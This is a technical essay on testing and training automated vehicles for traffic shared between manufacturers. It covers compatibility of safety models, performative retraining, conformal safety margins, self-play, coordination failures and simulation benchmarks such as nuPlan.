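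For situations without a specific rule, the standard is again the competent and careful human driver. The regulation describes such a driver with two computer models, which assessors can run through simulated cut-ins to decide whether a human could have prevented the crash. One, from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, either doesn't react or brakes fully. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can also slow down early when a risk is developing. It is uncertain how closely the models match real drivers. In a simulation of 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a naturalistic driving study, both models reacted rather differently from the actual drivers, and one generally braked later than they did.

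The regulation also has a table of minimum following distances. At 60 kilometres per hour, the minimum is 26.7 metres, while the RSS formula gives 30.2 metres with the values from the example above. A vehicle can therefore comply with the UN table and still be too close by another maker's RSS settings.

### Makers with different values

Two vehicles can be compatible even if their makers assume different things about other traffic. If one maker assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² and another assumes 10, both are safe as long as nobody brakes harder than 8. The second maker's vehicle just leaves longer gaps. Vehicles become incompatible when one does something that another's maker assumed it wouldn't do. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, observe that IEEE 2846 doesn't prescribe a procedure for checking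 conformity and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another.

They show how this can fail for vehicles that each pass a test with the same reference vehicle. In their model, vehicles travel in a line at the same speed with equal gaps until the leader makes an emergency stop. Each vehicle has its own braking rate and reaction delay. Suppose, for illustration, the speed is 20 m/s and the gap is 20 m. The reference vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 seconds, vehicle C at 6 m/s² after 0.9 seconds, and vehicle D at 8 m/s² after 0.9 seconds. The table gives the gap that remains once both vehicles in a pair have stopped.

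| Following vehicle | Behind the reference vehicle | Behind C | Behind D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference vehicle | 10.0 m | 10.0 m | 1.7 m |
| C | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | −6.3 m |
| D | 10.3 m | 10.3 m | 2.0 m |

C and D are each safe with the reference vehicle in either order, and each is safe with copies of itself. But when C follows D, its gap is 6.3 metres too short, and they collide. The reference vehicle could follow D safely only because it reacts faster than C.

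Li and colleagues then work out which vehicles would be safe with the reference vehicle and with every combination of vehicles compatible with it. In this model, such a vehicle must brake no harder than the reference vehicle. It must also stop within the reference vehicle's stopping distance, unless it could safely follow even the hardest-braking vehicle possible. D fails because it brakes too hard, and C fails because it needs too much distance to stop. If the regulator adds more reference vehicles, more designs can qualify, because the added vehicles set limits in advance on how hard any vehicle may brake and how much distance it may take to stop.

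The drawback of limiting braking is that a vehicle should brake as hard as it can if a child runs into the road, even if the vehicle behind has assumed that it won't. A regulator would probably do better to set the assumed limit near what tyres can deliver and accept longer gaps between vehicles. The model leaves out steering, hills and wet roads, so it can show that separately tested vehicles may be incompatible, but not how often real ones are.

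Incompatibility becomes much more common when vehicles need a shared rule for who gives way. In a second simulation, robots moved through a grid-shaped warehouse, each following one of 256 possible yielding rules. Only 38 of the rules worked when every robot used the same one, and no set of more than five rules worked together. Robots that yielded to the left collided with robots that yielded to the right, although either rule worked well when every robot used it. A manufacturer that tests its vehicles mainly with copies of themselves could miss the same problem.

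### When deployment changes the data

Instead of fixing limits in advance, a maker can keep collecting data and retrain its prediction model as traffic changes. The difficulty is performative shift, since each new model also changes the traffic. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this problem a mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. A model is performatively stable if

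$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where Z is an observation and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. In words, the model makes the best available predictions for the traffic that it has itself helped to create. Retraining on that traffic returns the same model, so θ_PS is called a stable point.

A robotaxi might forecast the share θ of drivers who will give way to it at merges, and drive more boldly when the forecast is higher. If drivers respond to bolder driving by giving way less, the true share might be 0.9 − 0.5θ. The maker starts with a forecast of 90 per cent and finds that only 45 per cent give way. It retrains the system to forecast 45 per cent, and then 67.5 per cent give way. The next two rounds of retraining lead to 56 and 62 per cent, and the forecasts eventually settle at 60 per cent.

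They settle because each change in the forecast causes a smaller change in behaviour. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. The robotaxi example uses squared error, so γ/β is 1, and its ε is 0.5. If drivers react more strongly than the condition allows, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, no driver gives way to a vehicle that expects to be let in, and every driver gives way to one that doesn't. Retraining then switches the forecast between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

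A stable point is defined by prediction error, so it does not guarantee safety. The robotaxi at 0.6 forecasts correctly, but it may drive so boldly that the other 40 per cent of merges are dangerous. A stable model does not always have the lowest prediction error either, because another model might change traffic in a way that makes it easier to predict.

Newer results relax the condition on ε. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model. Suitably restrained retraining then converges towards that part, however strong the model's influence is. On the road, physical limits on braking might be independent of the model in this way, but a driver's willingness to give way might not be. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a random mixture of successive models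 can be stable even where no single model is. This result requires no assumption about how people react, only a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A maker could imitate the mixture by running several software versions at once, though each extra version would add new pairings of systems in traffic. These are theorems about prediction, and none of the three papers tests them on vehicles.

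### Several makers retraining

With several makers, each one's data depend on everybody's models. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the stable point to this case: no maker can improve its predictions on the data that all the current models produce together. If all makers retrain at the same time, they reach a unique stable point when

$$\rho=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\beta_i\gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2}<1$$

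The letters now have different meanings. γ_i is how strongly the makers' joint choices affect maker i's data, β_i is how strongly those data affect its loss, and α is the curvature. Each additional maker increases the sum, so if four makers have equal terms, each term must be below 0.5, compared with below 1 for a single maker. Retraining that worked well for a maker when it was alone on the streets may therefore stop working after others arrive.

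Whether makers retrain together or in turn can also determine whether their forecasts converge. Suppose two makers forecast how often other drivers will give way, and the true share for each is 1.26, minus 0.5 times its own forecast, minus 0.6 times the other maker's forecast. The stable point is 0.6 for both. Each maker's retraining would converge if the other's forecast stayed fixed. But if both start at 0.7 and retrain together, they both move to 0.49, then 0.72, then 0.47, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns, the first moves to 0.49 and the second to 0.62, then the first to 0.65 and the second to 0.56, and the forecasts close in on 0.6.

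Taking turns doesn't always help. If higher forecasts make drivers give way more often, with the same strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the forecasts move further and further from the stable point whether or not the makers take turns. Real makers also release updates on their own schedules, so a maker often won't know whether a change in its data came from its own update or another maker's.

### Conformal prediction when the policy changes

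Retraining theory describes where a sequence of models will end up. A maker also needs to know that the next update is safe, and some researchers use conformal prediction for this. The method measures how far recorded road users strayed from their predicted paths, then sets a margin wide enough to cover most of those errors. With 1,000 recordings and a target of 90 per cent, the margin is the 901st smallest error. A new road user will stay within it with at least 90 per cent probability if the new case comes from the same distribution as the recordings. A new driving policy, the rule the vehicle uses to choose its actions, can break that condition because other road users react to what the vehicle does.

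Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the reaction. They proceed in episodes. In each one they run the current policy, record how others move, and compute the margin q that this policy needs. Before the next policy goes into use, they enlarge the margin to

$$r_{\text{next}}\ge q+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi_{\text{next}}-\pi\rVert_\infty$$

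where the last factor is the largest change in the vehicle's control input at any moment, and β_T limits how far others' paths can shift per unit of change. If a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most half a metre, an update that changes the acceleration by 0.4 m/s² adds 0.2 metres to the margin.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the recordings produce a valid margin, meaning that the other road users will stay within it in the next episode with probability at least 1 − α. If the planner finds a path that avoids the whole margin, the vehicle is safe with at least that same probability, 1 − α. There is no fixed limit on how much the policy can change, but larger changes require larger margins, and eventually no path avoids the margin.

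The margin and the policy influence each other, and κ is the product of their sensitivities to one another. The quick formula for the next margin works only if κ is below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below one third.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the target was 90 per cent and each episode had 1,000 runs. The margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, while the share of pedestrian paths within the margin and the share of runs in which the car stayed safe both remained at the target. When the researchers recalibrated after each episode without the allowance for the policy change, the share of paths within the margin fell to near zero in the early episodes. A margin of 0.54, calibrated once and never updated, also failed to contain most paths.

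Their other simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others. The margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre by the fifth update, which let the quadcopter fly a straighter path. The margin did settle, but the convergence proof didn't apply because κ was 0.6. No method had a collision, even those without a valid allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the five other quadcopters, which had all trained together to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about vehicles that different makers trained separately.

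*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) presents a method that also recalibrates repeatedly as the surrounding vehicles respond, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three vehicles, its success rates were up to 9.6 per cent higher than those of other conformal methods. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with external changes, such as denser traffic or different social norms.

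The guarantee would be difficult to apply to traffic with vehicles from several makers. β_T has to cover the sharpest reaction of any vehicle nearby, and planners can react very sharply. At a merge, if one vehicle approaches slightly more slowly, the other may go ahead instead of giving way. A small change in policy then causes a large change in the other vehicle's path, and the required margin may be too wide to use. The allowance also covers only reactions to the maker's own update. If a rival releases new software, the recordings are out of date even though the maker has changed nothing.

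A 90 per cent guarantee is also far weaker than road safety requires. With the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence would take more than 150 million runs per episode. The rule of three, which is also used for crash-free miles, gives a tighter bound that could reduce this to about 30,000 runs, but those runs would have to include the vehicles that the maker's system will meet on the road.

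### Worst-case limits and overcautious driving

Defenders of RSS can reply that a guarantee based on worst-case braking holds however often vehicles brake hard. It also holds whoever makes the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle can't brake harder than the assumed limit. This is a real advantage over any method that estimates frequencies from past traffic, and in a single lane it may be the best answer available.

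Allowing for harder braking by the vehicle ahead requires a longer gap, which reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry. In the example at 20 metres per second, assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² requires a gap of 40.4 metres. If every vehicle is five metres long and keeps that gap, a lane carries about 1,590 vehicles an hour. Raising the assumed limit to 10 m/s² reduces this to about 1,430. With no limit, the rear vehicle has to treat the one ahead as if it were already standing still, so the gap grows to 65.4 metres and the lane carries about 1,020 vehicles an hour. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps, and the vehicle then has to drop back again.

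Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned from the start that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver assistance, also treats agile driving as a goal. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make the same criticism of planners that rely on worst-case assumptions about interaction, although their method starts from a cautious margin of this kind and narrows it with data.

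When one vehicle follows another, its safety guarantee can use a physical limit on how hard the one in front can brake, because tyres have limited grip. Physical limits are much less useful for a vehicle in the next lane, which could swerve across at any moment. A vehicle that prepared for this could never drive alongside another. It has to assume that the other vehicle will stay in its lane or move over at a reasonable speed, and the standard for a reasonable speed still comes from watching people drive.

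## Driving models trained on human data in traffic with automated vehicles

Recordings of human drivers supply test conditions and safety limits, and developers also use them to train the software that predicts other vehicles' movements and plans the automated vehicle's own. This can go wrong if the software's mistakes take the vehicle into situations that the recordings don't contain, or if another vehicle doesn't respond as a person would.

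### Learning from recordings

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning. The developer collects N examples, each with a situation s_i and the action a_i that a human driver took in it. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a driving policy π_θ to minimise the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),a_i\big)$$

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the human's. Prediction models learn from the same recordings, but they learn to forecast where the surrounding vehicles went next. Rahmani and colleagues explain that a policy's actions help determine the next situation it faces, whereas a predictor only observes.

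A policy's errors can therefore build up. Recorded drivers mostly stay near the middle of their lane, so a policy that drifts towards the edge has few examples of that situation, and its next action is likely to be worse. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second during a 20-second merge, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake each time. If it recovers at once from any mistake, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.02. If every decision after the first mistake is also bad, the expected number is about 2, a hundred times as many. Real policies fall between these two cases.

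DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces this problem. The developer lets the policy drive, usually in simulation, asks an expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The data then cover more situations, but the policy still meets the same kinds of driver. If the simulated drivers give way as people do, the policy will rarely reach a state in which two vehicles have both held their speed for four seconds. The expert's answer also depends on how they expect the other driver to respond, so advice that works with a human driver may be wrong for another maker's automated vehicle.

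Developers can supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Rahmani and colleagues describe a Waymo method that combines the two. With over 100,000 miles of real driving data, it made the policy more robust in difficult situations. Developers can also add fixed safety rules. *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on distribution shift. The winner combined learned policies with a rule-based collision detector that could trigger emergency braking, so a wrong prediction would not necessarily cause a crash.

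The competition couldn't show how different systems would cope with each other. In 57 of its 128 scenarios, the surrounding vehicles repeated recorded movements without reacting, and in the rest the simulator controlled them. Some tasks required up to three vehicles to cooperate, but the same team's software controlled all of them.

### Prediction errors in encounters

A driver at a junction may turn or go straight on, so a predictor usually offers several possible paths. A common score, the minimum average displacement error, counts only the closest one:

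$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat{y}^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert$$

K is the number of paths, T the number of moments at which they are compared with reality, ŷ a predicted position and y the actual one. The score does not depend on the probability the model assigned to the closest path. In the merge of vehicles A and B, A's model might assign a probability of 95 per cent to B falling back and 5 per cent to B holding its speed. If B holds its speed, the error is close to zero because the less likely path fits, even though A had planned for the other one. The Argoverse 2 benchmark partly corrects this by adding (1 − p)² to the error at the end of the closest path, where p is that path's predicted probability. The penalty here would be 0.90, compared with 0.0025 if p had been 95 per cent.

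Average scores also hide how predictors perform when vehicles interact. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searched four public datasets for moments when vehicles would have to brake or accelerate to avoid each other. About 3 per cent of scenarios contained such an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1 per cent between more than two. The study then tested four leading predictors on their usual test data and on the 1,000 most intense interactions. Average displacement errors were 23 to 145 per cent higher on the interactions. For a predictor trained on Waymo's data, the share of cases in which every predicted path missed the vehicle's final position by more than a set distance rose from 19 to 36 per cent.

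The drop would probably be smaller for typical interactions, since the researchers chose the most intense ones. Their test also compares ordinary driving with difficult driving, rather than human partners with automated ones. But InterHub labels whether an automated vehicle took part in each interaction, so a researcher could compare the errors of a predictor trained on human driving in interactions with and without automated vehicles. The two groups would have to match in speed, road layout and intensity, or the comparison would mix the effect of the partner with the effect of the situation.

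Without such a split, a large error could go unnoticed, just as a pooled crash rate can hide one dangerous pairing. If a predictor's error were five times as large for another maker's vehicles, and those vehicles made up 1 per cent of the test cases, the average error would rise by only 4 per cent.

### Testing a driver model on its own data

Some planners use a model of a human driver to calculate how the driver would respond to each action the automated vehicle might take. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested one such model against drone recordings of German highways. In the model, drivers try to keep their preferred speed, stay in their lane, stay on the road and keep away from other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning was used to estimate from each driver's movements how much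 weight that driver gave to each goal.

The researchers tried to fit a separate copy of the model to each of 5,581 lane changes and succeeded with 3,279. They then ran each fitted copy from the start of its own lane change and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles. Only 40.2 per cent of the copies changed lanes as the human had. Another 26.7 per cent hit a vehicle and 15.0 per cent left the road, neither of which any driver in the sample had done.

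Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the way the model measured risk. People often change lanes fairly close to a vehicle in the next lane. The model measured risk only by distance, so it could fit this behaviour only by giving little weight to avoiding collisions. With that low weight, the copy stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle ahead. More data would have helped little, and the researchers recommended measuring risk by the time left before a collision instead.

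Each copy failed in the same situation it had learned from, so distribution shift did not cause the failure. The model was also simple and planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate that of current systems. But the underlying weakness has persisted. Rahmani and colleagues find that newer models with excellent prediction scores can still drive unsafely or unrealistically when they control vehicles in simulation. A maker needs to rule out such failures with human partners before testing with automated ones. Otherwise it can't tell whether errors come from the change of partner or from a model that was already poor.

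### How similar are human and automated driving?

Models trained on human driving would carry over well if automated vehicles drove much as people do, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Jiang and colleagues say that current automated vehicles are often too cautious around people. They also cite an earlier finding that studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether people interact differently with automated vehicles than with each other, partly because their data were limited.

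Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found a close similarity in one respect. They trained neural networks to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The prediction has a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how much the acceleration should vary around that mean. They then subtracted the predicted mean from the actual acceleration and divided the result by the predicted standard deviation. The probability δ that this deviation exceeds a size σ, in either direction, follows a shifted power law:

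$$\delta=\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k},\qquad a>0,\;k<0$$

The parameter a sets the scale, and k determines how slowly the probability falls as deviations grow. The curve fits both human and automated driving well, with an average R² of about 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Chen and colleagues fixed a at 5, the average size of k was 0.210 for human drivers and 0.209 for automated vehicles. They suggest the values are so close because many automated controllers learned from human drivers.

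Few of the vehicles in this comparison had an automated driving system. Going by their names, seven of the nine datasets labelled "AV" come from adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The other two are from Waymo and Argoverse 2. The comparison covers acceleration and braking but not steering. In a separate experiment, a simple hand-tuned controller had a k with a magnitude of only 0.127, so automated vehicles need not vary as much as people do.

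The shape of the curve is also much more consistent across datasets than its parameters. It fits both the Waymo data and CATS, one of the adaptive cruise control datasets, with an R² above 0.99. But the probability of a deviation of more than 20 predicted standard deviations is about 1 in 2,200 with the parameters fitted to the Waymo data and about 1 in 129,000 with those fitted to CATS.

The neural networks may also account for part of the tail. If a network predicts the standard deviation correctly, dividing the deviations by it should give values with a standard deviation of 1. The curve with a at 5 and k at −0.21 has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The networks seem to have underestimated the normal variation, which makes ordinary movements look more extreme than they are.

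Chen and colleagues also used the curve to simulate traffic. With human data, it produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2, while a normal distribution produced none in 35.3 million miles. This supports the claim that normal distributions leave out too many rare movements. The match with the real crash rate is weaker evidence because, judging by the reported test statistic, the simulated rate is based on only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles. A separate simulation based on Waymo data produced 1.3 crashes per million miles, against a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0. Neither simulation combined human and automated vehicles.

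The regularity could still help a developer who has only a few recordings of a new maker's vehicles. The developer could assume the same type of curve, estimate its one or two parameters, and simulate rare movements more realistically than with a bell curve. But the developer needs data on the vehicle itself to estimate its average response. At a merge, two vehicles could vary around their averages in the same way even though one normally makes room and the other normally holds its speed.

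The curve also describes one vehicle at a time. Suppose each of two vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an extreme deviation at a given moment. If the deviations are independent, both vehicles deviate once in a million moments. If the same event triggers both deviations, for instance a reflection that both systems mistake for an obstacle, both vehicles could deviate once in a thousand moments.

### Missing data on mixed traffic

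To learn those average responses, developers need recordings of traffic with many automated vehicles. Rahmani and colleagues point out that most current methods either model every vehicle as human-like or focus on a single automated vehicle. They call for datasets that follow interactions over long periods and with different shares of automated vehicles in traffic. Such data did not exist at scale when they published their survey in 2026. The major public datasets they list date from 2024 or earlier and come mostly from a few cities in the United States, Europe and Singapore.

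Data from a single penetration rate would not be enough, because people may change their habits as they meet automated vehicles more often. Recordings made when automated vehicles are rare also contain hardly any encounters between them. Jiang and colleagues found 28,666 interactions in Waymo's public dataset. If one in a thousand involved two automated vehicles, about 29 examples would have to cover every manoeuvre and pairing of systems.

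Even a large dataset records only what happened, whereas a planner has to predict how another vehicle would respond if its own vehicle acted differently. If drivers in the recordings gave way mainly when the automated vehicle was already ahead, the data can't show whether they would also give way to one beside them. Rahmani and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the behaviour of automated vehicles in controlled deployments to see how people respond. Two makers could run similar tests with each other's vehicles, ideally on a closed track first.

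### Training by self-play

Self-play avoids the shortage of recordings. Many copies of a policy drive together in simulation and learn by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashing. According to *TerraZero* (2026), self-play is appealing because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the encounters get harder without anyone having to design them.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy through self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The policy used no human data in training but outperformed the best earlier systems on recorded scenes with human drivers. This is evidence that a policy can cope with kinds of partner it did not train with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

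The second figure is much weaker evidence of how the policy would drive among unfamiliar partners. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes the result as more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a self-play evaluation, so the same policy drove the surrounding vehicles.

The developers randomly vary how much weight each copy gives to different goals, so the copies don't all drive alike. In Sisask and colleagues' version, some simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore them. But as *SHRED* (2026) notes, all the vehicles in the original work shared one network and the same model of vehicle motion. Another maker's planner could differ in ways that no weighting of goals would reproduce, such as a longer reaction delay or a fixed rule for which vehicle goes first.

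Sisask and colleagues tried to repeat the approach with smaller networks and a map of Tartu in Estonia. They tested their policies in the CARLA simulator, where other software controls the surrounding vehicles. On one set of routes, their policies scored about 30, compared with 93 for the original, and became blocked in 17 per cent of the tests. Some of these blockages were standoffs in which the policy pulled out to overtake as another car approached, both braked in time, and neither then cleared the way. In others, the policy stopped in a tight turn with no other car involved. The original policy was never blocked on any of the three sets of routes, so self-play does not inevitably produce standoffs.

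The new policies had no reward for making a full stop at stop signs, so they generally stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. The researchers reviewed 117 stop-sign violations and found that 14 per cent created a dangerous situation. Two of the collisions with other vehicles happened because the policy did not give way at a four-way stop. Copies that share a behaviour can learn to allow for it, but a vehicle that did not learn alongside them has had no chance to.

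### Coordination with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner without having trained with it first. Self-play works well in two-player games such as Go partly because the players' interests are completely opposed, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, explains why this guarantee disappears when the players have a common interest. Several solutions can then be equally good, but only if everyone chooses the same one, as with the yielding rules in Li and colleagues' warehouse simulation.

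Self-play improves how a system handles encounters with its own copies, but not necessarily encounters with another maker's vehicles. If two makers' systems each settle at random on one of two workable conventions for merging, there is a 1 in 2 chance that they settle on the same one. If the same is true, independently, for each of ten types of encounter, the chance that they match on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

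Traffic law determines many of these choices and local driving habits determine others, so real makers don't choose at random. Training on human data helps here, because two makers that imitate drivers in the same city will often learn the same convention. But imitation can fail where human drivers adapt to each other, as in the merge of A and B.

Hammond and colleagues tested language models trained on conflicting driving conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on an American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4 generated the training examples, and people reviewed them. An image-reading version of GPT-4 described road scenes, and the two fine-tuned models chose what to do. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent), whereas models without the fine-tuning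 failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent).

These failure rates can't be used as estimates for real traffic, because the models chose actions from written descriptions and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The two rules chosen for the test also contradict each other, while manufacturers operating in one city have to follow the same law. The experiment does show that training can make each system follow its own rule correctly and still make the pair fail. On real roads, this is more likely with behavior the law doesn't specify, such as how long to wait at a junction before going first.

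Vehicles could avoid some of these failures by signaling their planned actions. Hammond and colleagues caution that communication may be too slow or resource-intensive for split-second decisions, and that the systems would also need a shared definition of each message. They add that systems built from the same underlying model may be better able to predict one another. If several makers bought the same model from one supplier, their vehicles might coordinate better, but they could also share its faults.

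Some researchers combine self-play with human data. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, so its method adds a reward for driving that a large model trained on recorded driving rates as human-like. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues need only a small amount of human data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). *TerraZero* objects to a similar method, arguing that imitation keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and limits what self-play can discover.

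When vehicles from several makers share the road, training on human data could give their systems common conventions, and self-play could prepare them for encounters missing from that data. A maker could also train its policy against several independently developed policies, but without access to its rivals' software, it would still have to guess how their vehicles behave.

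## Simulation tests with one and with several automated vehicles

A manufacturer of automated vehicles that can't access its rivals' software has to test against substitutes for their vehicles. In most simulations, a single automated vehicle drives among vehicles that replay recorded driving, follow a script or imitate human drivers. Fewer researchers put several automated vehicles on the same simulated road.

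### Replayed and reactive traffic

nuPlan is a benchmark that tests planning software in recorded street scenes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes its two kinds of surrounding traffic. In log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements exactly. This is realistic while the tested vehicle does what the recorded driver did, but the simulation soon stops making sense if it does anything else. For example, a replayed car will drive straight into a tested vehicle that has stopped where the original driver kept going.

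The alternative is to use reactive agents, which respond to the tested vehicle. nuPlan's agents start from a recorded position and speed, follow the centre of their lane, and set their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In its usual form, this is

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

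where v is the agent's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s* consists of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react even in this mode, because nuPlan's developers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

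A third option is to learn the agents' behaviour from recordings. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes agents based on a model called SMART, which divides movement into 1,024 standard short pieces. SMART predicts each vehicle's next piece from the map and the movements of the other vehicles, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The choice of agents matters in a test of vehicle B, which joins from the entry lane in the earlier merge example. With log replay, a main-road driver who slowed down in the recording slows down at the same moment in the test, whatever B does. An IDM agent responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it does not react to B until B has moved over. A learned agent will usually make room, as people do. The maker of B could therefore get three different results for the same software, and none of them would show what happens when B meets vehicle A.

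Researchers are making the learned agents behave more like human drivers. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't react to vehicles hidden from its view. The agent first learns to imitate recorded drivers, then is rewarded for encounters whose features, such as the time left before a collision, are common in the recordings. At one American intersection, its mismatch with real encounters on five such features was 40 to 87 per cent smaller than SMART's, though SMART ran with placeholder map data, which may explain part of the gap. This progress could be unhelpful to a maker preparing for multi-vendor traffic, because the reward discourages behaviour that is rare among people.

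### Planner rankings with different background traffic

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM agents with learned ones and tested planners in both kinds of traffic. The table gives the scores of four of these planners on a set of difficult scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine measures such as collisions, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Type | Score with IDM agents | Score with learned agents |
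|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |

With IDM agents, PDM-Closed scored highest of the four planners and PlanTF lowest. With learned agents, both learned planners scored higher than PDM-Closed, and PlanTF gained 13 points, although the planners hadn't changed. A likely reason is that each type of planner did better among vehicles that drove like it. PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate its candidate plans, while the two learned planners imitate people, as the learned agents do.

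*CaRL* (2025) found a similar effect on another nuPlan test set. Planners trained by imitation scored between 85 and 90 in log replay but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. PDM-Closed scored over 92 in both. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic, so a learned planner can do well in both.

Neither comparison includes another maker's system. The IDM agents may be the closest substitute for other automated vehicles, since they stay in the middle of their lane and follow a fixed rule. Imitation-trained planners had trouble with them, which is weak evidence that a planner that drives well among human-like drivers doesn't always drive well among automated vehicles. It also means that a planner's rank in one kind of simulated traffic is a poor predictor of its rank among other makers' vehicles.

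### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing applies importance sampling to simulated traffic. In 2021, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* tested two simple driving systems on a simulated highway, with traffic based on recordings from Michigan. The method made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, then weighted the results to correct for this. It was as accurate as testing in normal simulated traffic and several orders of magnitude faster.

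Liu and colleagues use this method for city driving. At each time step, their simulator calculates how critical each nearby vehicle j is:

$$C_j=\sum_{u}P(u\mid s)\,P(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

Here s is the current situation and u is an action the vehicle could take. The first factor is how often a human driver would take that action, and the second is the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle. The simulator selects the most critical vehicle and makes its dangerous actions more likely, while all the others drive normally. Each run then gets the weight

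$$W=\prod_k\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

where q is the probability of an action in the modified traffic and k counts the time steps.

Suppose a human in the other lane refuses to give way in 1 of 10,000 merges, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 2. Each merge with a refusal then gets a weight of 0.0002. If the tested vehicle crashes in 50 of 1,000 simulated merges, and the human refused to give way in all 50, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

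If another maker's vehicles, which never give way, take part in 20 per cent of merges, refusals rise from 0.01 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the correct weight becomes 0.4. The same 50 crashes then imply a crash rate of 2 per cent, 2,000 times the original estimate. A tester can still use the simulated merges, but only if they know how often the new vehicles refuse to give way.

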